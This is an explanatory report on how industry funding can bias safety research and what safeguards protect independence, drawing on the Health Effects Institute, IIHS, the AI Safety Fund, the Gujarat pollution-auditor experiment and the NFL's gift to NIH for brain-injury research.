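# Independence safeguards for industry-funded safety research bodies

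## What industry-funded safety research bodies are

An industry-funded safety research body studies the harms of a product, or pays others to study them, with money from companies that have a stake in the findings. The funders may make the product, as when carmakers fund research into exhaust fumes, or belong to another industry that bears part of the cost of the harm, as when insurers fund crash tests. Regulators use the findings to set standards and buyers use them to choose a car, so it matters whether the funding has biased them. Funder influence is any effect of a funder's interests on what researchers study, how they study it, or what they publish.

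### Why companies pay, and why outsiders doubt the results

Companies fund these bodies partly because the law may require them to show that their products do no unreasonable harm, and regulators may distrust results from the companies' own laboratories. A joint programme also costs each firm less than doing the same work alone. A company also gains standing with customers and legislators if it can point to safety research that it pays for but does not run. Most of these motives contributed to the founding of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American body that studies air pollution from vehicles.

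During the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the carmakers disagreed over the health science behind the Clean Air Act's rules. Congress tightened the Act in 1977. Section 202(a)(4), now in the United States Code's *Emission Standards for Moving Sources* (2023), bars carmakers from meeting the emission limits with a device that itself creates an unreasonable risk to health, and EPA must consider pollutants that no standard yet covers. A catalyst that removed one gas but gave off a worse one could break this rule. An accompanying amendment required manufacturers to prove to EPA that a new model met the requirement before the agency would certify it, so in practice carmakers had to test how their exhaust affected people's health.

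In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Greenbaum, then HEI's president, described the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Diesel was one subject of dispute. In the winter of 1977–78 it became known that diesel exhaust had caused mutations in bacteria in an EPA laboratory. The test suggested that the exhaust might cause cancer but did not prove it. Diesel cars were selling fast at the time, and General Motors was the biggest American producer. According to India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust* (2001), an interview about HEI, both sides were frustrated at debating health effects for so long while being able to do little about them. In 1978 and 1979 EPA's administrator and the chief executives of the car companies discussed a better way to produce science they could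 all trust, and in 1980 they launched HEI.

The arrangement was also cheap. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that EPA got two dollars of research for every federal dollar because 24 car and engine manufacturers were also paying. The manufacturers likewise got two dollars of research for every dollar they paid, and could split their share 24 ways.

Outsiders have good historical reasons to be wary of industry-funded safety research. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how the tobacco industry worked for years to deny and distort the evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. According to *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, The Lancet retracted a fifty-year-old commentary after learning that its author had been a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson. In 2018, journalists revealed that a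 German car industry lobbying group with a scholarly name had commissioned a test in which monkeys inhaled diesel fumes, in the hope of showing that the fumes were harmless.

In the last two cases, the funder wholly or partly concealed its role. A body that names its funders avoids that problem, but disclosure does not change which findings the funders would prefer.

The Lancet's commentator had a conflict of interest, meaning a tie, such as employment or shareholding, that could sway someone's judgement. People disagree about how strictly to apply the idea. In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, testimony to a congressional committee, Greenbaum (2012) argued against excluding scientists merely because industry or EPA had once funded them, since some of the best experts have taken money from several sides. On this view, only a real and current conflict should disqualify a scientist.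 A stricter rule would look more impartial but leave fewer people who know the subject.

### Three bodies

HEI is a nonprofit in Boston. According to an undated EPA project summary, half its core money comes from the agency and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines in the United States. This is joint funding: core money from both government and industry, usually in roughly equal shares. A board whose members the sponsors approve, but who may not be affiliated with them, governs the institute. HEI pays scientists at universities and elsewhere to do the research, publishes their reports with a critical commentary on each, and takes no position on policy. By 2022 it had produced nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and literature reviews, by Greenbaum's count. (A reanalysis is a repeat of a study's calculations by a different team with access to the original data.)

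The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests cars and rates their safety. Three associations of American insurers founded it in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety, and it became a research organisation in its own right a decade later (IIHS, *Who we are*). More than a hundred insurers and two of their associations, listed in IIHS's *Member groups*, provide all its funding. They also govern it. Every member of the board announced in February 2026, except the institute's president, works for an insurer or an insurers' association (IIHS, 2026). IIHS also publishes research on drivers and roads, and a sister body compiles insurance losses by make and model.

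The AI Safety Fund, by far the youngest of the three, dates from October 2023 and has had a little over $10 million. It makes grants for research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The same four companies founded the Forum. The fund's administrator receives proposals and makes grants with the funders' money. The Meridian Institute did this until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has done it since. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Earlier money went into tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum's *Latest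 from the FMF* describes as a way to check whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

The three bodies differ most in their funders' relationship to the products being studied. HEI's funders include the firms whose emissions it studies, which would generally benefit if those emissions were found to be harmless. The EPA also funds HEI and has the opposite interest. IIHS is funded by insurers, which do not build the cars it tests and have little to gain from a favorable rating of a dangerous car, since they pay the claims after a crash. The AI Safety Fund resembles HEI in that its grantees study the products of companies that fund it, but its published list of backers includes philanthropists rather than a regulator.

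### From money to publication

A study of school buses shows where in the research process a funder can exert influence. With funding from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), Sara Adar of the University of Michigan studied whether children had benefited from a federal rebate programme that helped some school districts replace or refit old diesel buses. Her team compared pupils' health and school performance in about 400 districts that received funding with about 2,700 that did not (HEI, *Annual Report 2020*, 2020). Both kinds of HEI sponsor had a stake in the study, because engine makers had built the old buses and could sell the new ones, and EPA ran the rebate programme.

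HEI's sponsors commit funding for five years at a time. One EPA grant of $25 million, for example, ran from April 2020 to March 2025. A funder can reduce the money, delay it, attach conditions, or decline to renew it. A research body's own rules cannot prevent a funder from declining to renew, and its staff know this.

The next step is choosing the research questions. Adar's project belongs to what HEI calls accountability research, which examines whether clean-air measures did any good. HEI gathers suggestions for its five-year plans from sponsors, scientists, officials and campaign groups, and its scientific committees settle the final priorities. The process set out in the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) deliberately allows sponsors to contribute ideas and comment on draft calls for applications. A sponsor who didn't want a bus study could argue at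 this stage that it was too early to study the subject, or that something else was more urgent. If the argument succeeded, there would be no study to criticise.

After HEI issues a call for research, its sponsors play no part in choosing which studies to fund. Outside experts score the applications, a research committee recommends which to fund, and the board approves the choice. A rule that keeps funders out of a given decision is called a firewall. This one matters because HEI turns down most applicants. When it asked for studies of air pollution and COVID-19 in 2020, it received 45 letters of intent, invited 10 full proposals and funded 5. A funder with a vote could steer a whole programme by rejecting inconvenient projects, without interfering with any results.

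During a study, a funder could press for a design likely to miss an effect, such as one with too few districts or too short a follow-up. If the funder also holds the data or the product, it can be slow to hand them over. At HEI, the research committee reads the progress reports, and outside auditors check studies that involve human subjects or seem likely to be used in regulation.

Review can also be biased, since whoever picks the reviewers can pick lenient ones. HEI sends each final report to external experts and then to a review committee that had no part in the study. Greenbaum told Congress that at least two biostatisticians take part in every review and that HEI's contracts give it the right to see all the underlying data.

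At the last stage, publication, a funder could ask for delay or softer wording, or for a report not to be published at all. HEI publishes both positive and negative findings, which also counters a bias unrelated to sponsors, the preference of journals for studies that find an effect. Adar's study did find one, as replacing the older diesel buses led to better attendance and educational achievement. An EPA report to Congress on clean school buses later cited HEI-funded research on the subject. Sponsors can still publicise the findings that suit them and not mention the others.

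Nearly all of this is HEI's own description of its rules, which is good evidence of what the rules are but weaker evidence of how people behave under them. GAO's 1986 audit is an outside check, though an old one. GAO judged the research to be of high quality and saw no reason to stop the funding. It also reported that officials at EPA and in the industry thought HEI's work credible and objective. Although these officials represented HEI's funders, their agreement is some evidence of objectivity because the two sides were opponents, and a study biased towards one should have annoyed the other. It is weaker evidence on questions that neither side wanted to raise.

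### Bias in results and bias in the agenda

Bias in results is a skew in what a study finds or reports. It can come from the choice of comparison group, from leaving an outcome out of the write-up, or from drawing a conclusion stronger than the data justify. A second team with the original data can often catch it.

Agenda bias is bias in a body's research agenda, the set of questions it chooses to study or leave out. This bias can be strong even when every study is sound. Reanalysis does not help, because a study that nobody ran has no data to reanalyze.

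HEI's early planning shows how hard it is to recognise agenda bias. In the mid-1980s the institute drew up a strategy for research on car exhaust and health. According to *Project History and Organization* (Watson, 1988), its committees chose asthma, cancer, chronic lung disease and respiratory infection because people mostly take in exhaust by breathing it. They left out carbon monoxide, which HEI was already studying, as well as birth defects and kidney disorders, because the connection of these disorders to exhaust was less clearly established.

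These are respectable reasons that any scientific committee might give, though the last is a little circular, since a connection stays poorly established as long as nobody funds research on it. HEI's sponsors attended the 1985 meeting in Dearborn, Michigan, Ford's home town, where the audience heard and commented on outlines of the background papers. Scientists from General Motors, Ford and EPA were among the many outside reviewers of the drafts. Nothing in Watson's account suggests that a sponsor asked for birth defects to be dropped. But if one had asked in scientific terms, the list of topics would look the same. By 2020 HEI was funding a study on a related subject, traffic pollution and birth outcomes in Texas.

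Excluding funders entirely from setting the research agenda has a drawback, because they often know which questions an upcoming decision will depend on. In 1986 EPA rated at least 44 per cent of HEI's research as highly relevant to current policy. GAO was satisfied with HEI's findings but suggested a more open dialogue between EPA and HEI, so that more projects would be both relevant and mutually agreed. This meant giving EPA, a sponsor, more say over the research questions.

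When the AI Safety Fund began making grants in 2024, it would pay only for research on deployed versions of AI models, a condition published in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The limit is practical, since outside researchers can seldom get access to anything else, but it also rules out work on models that a company has built and not released. A later call for proposals, the fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, states that the fund is independent of its funders and that critical views of them will not rule out an award. This assurance protects applicants who criticize the funders, but whoever writes the call still chooses the topics.

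## How funders change research, and by how much

### The choice of question

In one example of agenda bias, five tobacco companies paid for studies through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine and public health, had examined the centre's projects with a colleague, Barnes, and described them in the National Academies' workshop record, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Most of the projects went through peer review, and none of those focused on second-hand smoke. They dealt with subjects such as whether carpets give off harmful gases and whether an office plant improves the air. The smaller number that did focus on second-hand smoke had no peer review and never appeared in the scientific literature, but they were useful in court cases.

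The carpet studies were useful to the companies because they supplied other suspects for bad indoor air.

Food companies also benefit from research into causes of ill health other than their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises a study by Fabbri and colleagues of publications from projects sponsored by food companies, mostly Coca-Cola. About 40 per cent dealt with physical activity and about 10 per cent with highly processed foods. This suggests agenda bias, but the sample included no research with other funders, so it cannot show that 40 per cent is unusually high. When the same group compared samples of nutrition research by funder, it found no statistically significant difference in topics, but so many of the papers failed to disclose industry money that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

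Fabbri, Bero and colleagues searched for every study of how industry sponsors affect research agendas, in any field, and found 36. In 19 of these, researchers had counted topics by type of sponsor. The counts showed that industry tends to favour work on things it can sell. Food companies, for example, prefer to study single nutrients, which they can add to a product, rather than whole diets. Another seven studies drew on internal company documents, which describe deliberate strategies to move a field towards topics that supported a company's legal and policy positions. In the remaining ten, which used surveys and interviews, researchers were generally aware of the risk of sponsor influence.

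Fabbri and colleagues grouped these studies by theme rather than combining their results, so nobody can say by what percentage industry money shifts a research agenda. Researchers also disagree about whether it shifts university research much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and points out that many rely on asking scientists, who may not notice what has influenced their choice of subject.

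### Comparisons, endpoints and missing trials

A company that funds a trial can choose a comparison that its product is likely to win. According to a 2006 overview of clinical trials described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind can leave doctors not knowing whether the new drug is better than a competitor's.

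Researchers are supposed to name in advance the main outcome that will decide whether a trial has succeeded, because a trial that measures many outcomes will often show an improvement in one of them by luck. Bero and her colleagues used internal company documents to check 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, as a treatment for nerve pain. In some cases the company had replaced the planned main outcome with one that was statistically significant. Four papers reported outcomes selectively and 11 analysed the data selectively.

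Seven of the 19 gabapentin trials were never published. A doctor who read every published paper on using the drug for nerve pain could not have known this. This kind of selection is much easier when the company controls the data.

Funders can also try to change the standard of proof. According to Bero, the tobacco industry promoted rules for judging evidence that required a study to find a larger effect to prove harm than to prove benefit. Second-hand smoke reaches many people but raises each person's risk only modestly, so such a rule would have helped the industry.

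### What reaches print

Medicine has a good estimate of how published results differ by funder. It comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Bero and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They found 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

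Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 64 in 100 industry trials would. The estimate comes from 25 of the papers, and Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. They could conclude almost nothing about side effects, because only four papers had compared them and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with a substantial bias in either direction.

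The usual quality checks did not reveal the reason. Reviewers of medical trials check whether the researchers randomised patients properly, hid the allocation, followed everyone up, and reported the outcomes they had planned. The industry's trials did no worse on any of these and slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools cannot detect. The choice of comparison treatment is an obvious candidate, because a trial against a weak competitor can still pass all these checks.

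The way authors frame their conclusions adds to the difference. Industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and their conclusions agreed with their results 0.83 times as often (based on six papers). Systematic reviewers can ignore a conclusion and use the numbers, but journalists and busy doctors often read only the conclusion.

Review articles leave even more room for framing, since their authors interpret a whole body of evidence. Barnes and Bero tested whether the conclusions of reviews on the health effects of second-hand smoke could be predicted by topic, year, peer review status or sponsor, and found that only the sponsor predicted them. Bero told the National Academies workshop that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times as likely as other reviews to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless.

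A figure this large makes sense only as a ratio of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that one in ten independent reviews found the smoke harmless, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 10 to 1, or about ten in eleven. That is still a far larger difference than any in the drug trials. Drug companies must satisfy a regulator with their trial data, whereas a review needs only an editor's approval.

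Odds ratios can also make a modest difference look large. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Where industry was the only funder, 92 per cent of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent where industry shared the cost with others. The odds ratio is 2.9, although 92 per cent is only about 1.15 times 80 per cent. The comparison suggests that joint funding is associated with less one-sided results. But these were the most cited trials of their period, and doctors are more likely to cite a treatment that works, so the sample probably contains too many favourable results in both groups.

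In nutrition the difference is larger. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times as high when the maker of the drink had paid for the study. The publications included 35 intervention studies, in which researchers changed what people drank and observed the effect. None of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

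### Correlation and cause

In all of these comparisons, researchers sorted existing studies by sponsor. Nobody assigned the sponsors at random, so the studies may have differed in other ways from the start. A drug company usually pays for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, whereas a public funder may pay for one because doctors doubt that the drug works. The company's trials would then succeed more often even if both ran their trials honestly.

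Companies may also seek out scientists who already agree with them. Some researchers who found second-hand smoke harmless may have believed this before they received any tobacco money, in which case the money increased their output without changing their minds. This is not much better for the public, but it calls for a different remedy. A rule that keeps funders from choosing the scientists might help, but a rule against interfering with results would not.

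Poor disclosure leads to the opposite error. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the most prominent papers on social media had discernible ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed any. Anyone who relied on the disclosures would count many industry-linked papers as independent and so underestimate the difference between the two groups. This is less of a problem for clinical trials, most of which declare their funding. The harder cases there are drugs whose manufacturer sponsored every trial, which leaves no independent trials for comparison.

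Internal documents are better evidence of cause, since they record what a company intended. The gabapentin papers show people replacing an endpoint, which no difference in the quality of the drug could explain. However, the public mostly sees such documents after lawsuits, which tend to involve companies already suspected of serious misconduct, so they are weak evidence of how common such conduct is.

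The 1.27 probably reflects both bias and the companies' skill in choosing products likely to succeed. It comes from companies that sponsor research on their own products, so it would not apply to a body with HEI's joint funding and firewall.

### Hoping to be hired again

Researchers may also censor themselves. A scientist who hopes for a second grant can drop an awkward question or soften a sentence without the funder asking, so there will be no written record of the funder's influence. The scientist may not be fully aware of doing it.

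There is little evidence on this. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* collects alcohol researchers' opinions rather than measurements, including one researcher's view that the bias is "subtle and pervasive". *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of people who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, notes that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding, even for tobacco. The best measurement of how people behave when they want a payer to hire them again comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in western India, which avoids the problems of the comparisons by sponsor.

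Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor, chosen and paid by the plant, visits three times a year, measures a fixed list of air and water pollutants, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The formal rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Even so, few people trusted the results. The plants that kept the old system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, and some auditors were evidently not taking them.

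Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they changed the system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

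- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

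To check how honest the auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants that were still under it, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent were over the limit and 19 per cent were in the range just below it. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

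The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. But auditors working under it still reported 39 per cent of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with the 14 per cent that the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors.

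Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The pollution estimate is less secure than the one for false readings because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

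The experiment cannot show which of the four changes were effective, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, so that pay probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecks. Higher pay without rechecks would not make audits more accurate. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the samples.

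### Why an audit is not research

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that people report more honestly when they no longer depend on whoever they are reporting on for their next job, and know that someone may check their work. HEI's common fund and firewall resemble parts of the system tested in Gujarat, but there are several reasons not to expect a similar 80 per cent improvement from a research body.

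Most importantly, the auditors did not choose what to study, because regulations set what they had to measure and where. An auditor could report a false figure for dust but could not decide to measure something else. The experiment therefore provides evidence about bias in results, but almost no evidence about agenda bias, which affects the choice of what to study.

The colleges could also check an auditor's reading within days by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can check that quickly whether traffic fumes cause birth defects. The nearest equivalent in research is a reanalysis, which involves no new measurements. Without a quick and trusted second answer, a funder cannot pay scientists for accuracy and would probably end up paying them to agree with whoever did the check.

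Random assignment works for auditors because one qualified firm can do the job about as well as another. A research body that assigned studies at random would lose the benefit of matching them to researchers' expertise. It can instead let people other than the funders choose who does each study. This removes the funder's hold over the researcher but introduces the preferences of whoever chooses.

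Lastly, the researchers raised the money in the Gujarat pool for the study, rather than collecting it from the plants. In an industry-funded body, the companies can still reduce or withdraw the whole pool, and the experiment did not test how auditors would behave if they feared that. The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

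### Topics in AI safety papers

Independent checks seem to be rare in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a researcher checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers is a tiny sample, and only one person coded them. The measure is also harsh, because replications normally come after the original paper, too late for it to cite them.

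There is more evidence on the choice of topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared publications from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025, and to sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

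Safety accounted for 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI in everyday use might do harm. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers touched on any of these areas, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. The table gives their counts, along with rates per 1,000 papers calculated from their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

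| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Share classed as safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28% |
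| Behaviour (such as persuasion and flattery) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

The gap between companies and universities comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Both published very little, and at about the same rate, on persuasion, auditing and copyright, where one might expect a company to be most reluctant. The companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This fits a fairly innocent commercial motive, since customers notice when a chatbot invents facts and the company gains by fixing it.

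Medicine and finance are also weak evidence of a gap in safety research, because most of the papers the search found in those fields were not about safety. A university with a hospital will publish papers on medical AI whatever its attitude to risk. Misinformation is more suggestive, but the search found only eight company papers on it, so different search terms could change the ratio considerably.

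The study covers only what the companies chose to publish as research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which often describe tests for risks such as persuasion. They also could not count work that stayed inside a company, and they suggest that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. A company that studied its product's harms and kept the findings private would look the same in these figures as one that never studied them.

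Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy among AI researchers that puts catastrophic risks first. Either could produce it, but they didn't test these explanations. Differences in access to models could also explain it. Company researchers can retrain and examine the newest models, so alignment is a natural subject for them, while academics can study bias in a model's answers without seeing how it works.

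The universities are not an independent comparison group either. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, but does not claim that these conflicts did any harm. If company money also influences which topics university researchers study, a comparison of the two groups will understate its effect.

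A better test would follow the same people under different employers, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms that worked under both systems. Such a test is possible because AI researchers often move between universities and companies. If their topics changed soon after they moved, this would be better evidence of an employer's influence than any difference between university and company researchers, although some will have moved because their interests had already changed.

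## Who pays, in what shares and on what terms

An AI researcher who dislikes an employer's influence can often find another job. A research body has more trouble replacing its funders.

A funder that is hard to replace can influence research without giving any orders. If staff expect a study to lose them their funding, they may drop the idea before anyone writes a proposal. The strength of this pressure depends mostly on the funder's share of the budget and how far ahead it has committed the money.

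### The power to withdraw

A hypothetical body spends $10 million a year, about as much as the AI Safety Fund has had in total. One funder supplies 40 per cent, or $4 million, and decides each December whether to pay again. Staff and offices cost $3 million and studies already in their second or third year cost $4 million, which leaves $3 million for new studies.

If a funder that provides 40 per cent of a body's $10 million budget leaves, the body has $6 million. Staff and offices take half of that, and the other half does not cover all the studies under way. The funder can therefore stop all new research and some current studies by leaving.

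Suppose that in March the director is considering a $400,000 study that might embarrass this funder. The director guesses that going ahead would raise the chance of losing the funder in December from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Those 10 extra percentage points, applied to $4 million, are an expected loss of $400,000 in the next year alone, which brings the study's total expected cost to $800,000. Even an honest director might spend the money on something else, and the funder would never learn that the study had been possible.

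With a five-year commitment, the director has much less to fear. In March of the first year, the funder has already promised $16 million for the next four years. The researchers could finish their work and publish it before the funder decides about year six, and the body would have had years to look for a replacement funder.

This protection weakens as the commitment nears its end, however. By March of the fifth year, the funder has promised nothing beyond December, and the director faces the same calculation as under yearly renewal. The stakes may even be higher, because the funder is about to decide on another $20 million at once. One solution is for the funder to add a year to the commitment every January, so that it always has several years left.

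| Terms | Promised for later years, in March of year 1 | Promised for later years, in March of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed every year | $0 | $0 |
| Committed for five years at a time | $16 million | $0 |
| Committed for five years and extended every year | $16 million | $16 million |

Dividing the $4 million among ten funders would also help, since losing any one of them would do little damage. It would help less if all ten belonged to the same industry, because they could all leave over the same study.

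All of this assumes that the funder keeps its promise. A contract is safer than a public pledge, but neither does much to protect the body's independence if the funder can refuse to pay for particular projects.

### The National Football League's gift

In September 2012 the National Football League (NFL) agreed to give $30 million for research on medical conditions common among athletes. It was the largest gift in the league's history, according to *The National Football League Commits $30 Million Donation* (2012) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The money was to pass through a separate foundation, which Congress had set up in 1990 to accept outside donations for NIH projects. NIH policy barred donors from any influence over grant decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study on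 football* (2016).

NIH initially said the NFL's gift came with no conditions. Two years later, an NIH official told ESPN that the league had kept a veto over the projects it funded (Connecticut Public, 2015). The league could not choose who won a grant, and NIH could still pay for a vetoed project from its own budget. But the veto turned a $30 million commitment into separate funding decisions, each of which the league could make after learning who would do the research.

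The dispute was over a $16 million study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that researchers have linked to repeated blows to the head. NIH gave the project to a team under Robert Stern of Boston University, a leading CTE expert. Stern had written that the NFL's legal settlement with former players would deny compensation to many who deserved it.

In December 2015 ESPN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the league had used its veto when it learned of Stern's role. The league called the report inaccurate and said that NIH made its own decisions. According to WCLK (2015), the foundation seemed to support the league, saying that the league had been willing to contribute and that NIH had decided to fund the whole study itself. ESPN's account could still be true, since the league could have been willing to contribute and still have sought a different researcher.

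Congressional investigators were harsher in May 2016, finding that league officials had pressed NIH to take the $16 million away from Stern and, according to Fortune's *NFL Health Officials Attempted to Influence NIH Brain Study* (2016), give it to a member of the league's own brain injury committee. When NIH refused, the league backed out and taxpayers paid instead, according to WGBH's *Report NFL Sought to Influence Study on Brain Injuries* (2016). The investigators judged that NIH had protected its grant review but that the foundation had failed as an intermediary, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016).

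KFF Health News' *Lawmaker* (2016) reported that the league called the allegations false. In addition, one party's staff wrote the report. The committee's Republican leaders did not endorse it, but in September 2016 they asked for an official investigation of how NIH had handled the funding, including its dealings with the foundation and the league. A campaign group obtained the emails under freedom of information law and released them with Knowledge Ecology International's *500+ Pages of Documents on NFL Attempts to Influence NIH Funding*, so readers can check some of the story.

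The NFL's partnership with the NIH ended in August 2017 with more than half of the $30 million unspent, according to Chiari (2017, *NFL to Conduct Own CTE, Brain Research; Partnership with NIH Ends*).

NIH's firewall kept Stern on the study because NIH could find another $16 million, which it then could not spend on other research. The imaginary body, with its $10 million budget, would have had to choose between keeping Stern and keeping the funder's money.

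The case also left evidence only because the league objected to a particular scientist after NIH had made its choice. If NIH's staff had foreseen the objection and planned a programme on knee injuries instead, there would have been no emails to release.

### HEI's two halves

HEI's core funders are EPA and the worldwide motor industry, whose different interests ought to protect it better than a single donor would. If either threatened to leave over a study, the other's money could keep the institute going. This works best when neither side pays much more than the other. According to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*, funding from the two is typically balanced.

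Funding looks less balanced in recent accounts. The table gives the main line items from the Health Effects Institute's annual report for 2025, in millions of dollars, with shares calculated from those figures.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core programme | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| EPA's share of these two lines | 45% | 30% |
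| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| EPA's share of all three lines | 56% | 58% |

EPA's share of the core funding fell by a third in a year because EPA contributed less, while industry's contribution hardly changed.

HEI reports the industry line as "other industry contributions" and does not divide it up, so the carmakers' share is unclear. The institute's supporters also include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and their money may be in this line or in another. If it is in this one, the carmakers pay less than $5.25 million and the gap between them and EPA is smaller than it looks. But oil companies would have had to supply about $3 million of the line for EPA and the carmakers to have paid equal amounts in 2025. Whether the money comes from carmakers or oil companies may not matter much for HEI's independence, because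 oil companies would also generally prefer findings that exhaust fumes are harmless.

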